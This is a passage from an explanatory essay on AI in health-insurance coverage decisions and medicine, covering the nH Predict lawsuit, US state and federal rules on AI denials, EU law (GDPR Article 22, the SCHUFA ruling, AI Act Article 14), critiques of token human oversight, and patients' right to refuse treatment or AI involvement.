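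The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators, but it does not have to reveal the model's data or source code. The order left open for later argument whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions at all. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

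One of the plaintiffs' theories of damages doesn't depend on the model being inaccurate. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that customers overpaid because their premiums paid for the promised review process and they got nH Predict instead. Under this theory, even someone whose coverage ended on the right day overpaid. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs replied that the request came too late.

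If the plaintiffs are right, the company owed its customers a human decision because it had promised one. Customers of an insurer that openly sold a cheaper plan with automated decisions could not make this argument, so any protection for them would have to come from regulation.

### What American rules require

Since January 2024, Medicare's rules have explicitly required private plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the physician's recommendations and clinical notes. The agency that runs Medicare said in February 2024 guidance that a plan may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. Before a plan issues a denial based on medical necessity, a physician or other suitable professional must also review it.

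These are separate protections. The first is about information, and a better model could meet much of that requirement. nH Predict compares a patient with a database, but a language model could read the therapist's note about the stairs. The second requires a human reviewer, no matter how well the software reads such notes.

California went further with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. An AI tool that an insurer uses to review care must take into account the patient's own clinical circumstances and may not rely only on group data. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not the tool, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

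The law restricts denials much more than approvals, which makes sense because a patient wrongly denied a week of rehabilitation has to pay for it or go without. If software wrongly approves the week, the insurer loses money and can fix its own system.

Other states have since passed similar laws, but these differ in how much human involvement they require. Texas forbids reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical denial personally and use independent judgement. Nebraska only prohibits using AI as the sole basis for a denial, so an insurer might argue that a brief look by an employee is enough.

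None of these state laws would have helped Lokken. Federal law largely displaces state regulation of Medicare Advantage, and state insurance law also does not apply to many large employers' health plans.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data.

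Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee merely confirms whatever the software recommends. For human involvement to count, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to. By the same reasoning, a predicted length of stay could count as an automated decision in Europe if an insurer nearly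 always ended payment on the predicted day.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not prevent it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. With few exceptions, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision.

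These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and health insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

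### A person to take the blame

All these rules assume that a human reviewer will actually review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that most of them require oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide. He argues that such policies make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because a person is checking it, and that they shift responsibility from the agency that chose the algorithm to the employee who uses it.

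The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that employee's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to automation suddenly had to fly by hand. Much of the later criticism concerned the pilots' errors, although the system's design had put them in that position.

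Doctors may end up in the same position. Toro-Tobon and his colleagues argue that a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors* reports a similar warning about a "no-win" position in which physicians are fully responsible for tools they may not understand. Christopher Myers, one of the researchers who gave the warning, compares this to asking pilots to design their aircraft while flying it.

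A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna shows how little a required reviewer might do. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the complaint alleges that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, a physician formally made every denial, but nobody read the files. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the patients asked a court in California in October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members.

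Green and Elish have a strong case against rules that require only a human signature. But letting software decide alone would spare the reviewer unfair blame and leave the woman with the broken hip with nobody to tell about her stairs. Some reviewers also catch errors, as the child welfare workers in the previous section did. Green doesn't propose dropping oversight. He wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and to submit that evidence for public approval.

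### What a real review needs

A reviewer needs enough time to disagree. A doctor who must review 60 denials in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which may be enough for a duplicate scan but not for three weeks of rehabilitation notes. Because agreeing with the model takes seconds and disagreeing requires reading the file and writing down a reason, a tight schedule encourages reviewers to agree even if nobody tells them to.

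The reviewer also needs information that the model didn't have, or at least the evidence behind its output. If she sees only "predicted stay: 20 days", she can't tell whether 20 is wrong for this patient. She should be able to read the therapist's notes and call the nursing facility. She also needs training. In the Gallup survey, 89% of clinicians had used AI at work in the past year, but only 20% had received any formal training in it.

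Her authority to refuse also means little if each refusal counts against her in a performance review, as departures from the predicted stay allegedly did at naviHealth. The Minnesota court apparently considered such penalties relevant, since it ordered the company to produce records of the coordinators' pay and discipline.

A reviewer's approval rate doesn't show whether these conditions hold. Someone who approves 98% of a model's decisions may be careless, or the model may be right 98% of the time. An insurer could test this by adding 50 deliberately wrong denials to a month's files and stopping them before they reached any patient. The review would be working if the reviewers caught 45 of them, but if they caught only 5, the insurer should not be able to cite it as a safeguard.

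The results would also help to divide responsibility fairly. It is reasonable to hold a reviewer responsible for an error she should have noticed if she had the time, the file and the power to refuse. The insurer should be responsible for the model, the workload and the targets, regardless of who signed the letter.

Genuine human review is expensive, so organisations can't provide it for every decision. epocrates summarises guidance from the American College of Physicians, which would confine autonomous AI to rare cases of low risk and low complexity, and always let a clinician step in. This is a cautious starting point. But if software proves more accurate than doctors at a riskier task, the College's limit will leave some patients with worse outcomes, and its defenders will have to weigh that harm openly.

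### The patient's right to refuse

A professional's power to override a model differs from a patient's right to refuse treatment, although both can stop a recommendation. A doctor who overrides a model is deciding for someone else, so she owes that person a reason, and we can ask whether her overrides improve results. A competent adult who refuses treatment is deciding about her own body, so nobody needs to show that patients who refuse do better on average. The pianist may refuse the cancer drug because of her hands, or for a reason that her doctor finds foolish.

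The patient's right to refuse would be just as strong in the imaginary clinic where software chooses as well as any doctor. That right allows software to make the recommendation, but the clinic has to tell her that she can say no and make sure she still gets the rest of her care if she does.

Refusing a treatment is also different from refusing to have AI involved. According to the Pew Research Center, 53% of American adults feel they have little or no say over whether a healthcare provider uses AI in their care, and 63% would like more. For *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care*, Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 patients at a Swiss hospital and 21 professionals who worked on medical AI. Some patients left the matter to their doctors, and others saw AI as something to accept or reject as a whole. The study warns that both responses can leave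 patients passive. A patient might accept AI reading her scan but still want a person to discuss surgery with her, and a single consent form for "AI" wouldn't let her choose each separately.

A right to refuse treatment does not help someone who wants treatment and can't get it. It could not help Lokken's family when his coverage ended. They needed someone with the power to approve more days, and they needed an appeal decided while he was still in rehabilitation.

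In *AI is forcing healthcare to decide whose autonomy it will protect*, Olenski (2026) points out that software may also narrow a patient's choices before the patient sees them, for example by deciding which appointment to offer or what to leave out of a summary. She argues that patients need to know when AI is influencing an important decision, and be able to correct the facts, question the output and reach a person with authority to reconsider the decision. Although the pianist can refuse a drug that her doctor offers, she can't ask for an alternative that the software removed from the list unless someone tells her about it.
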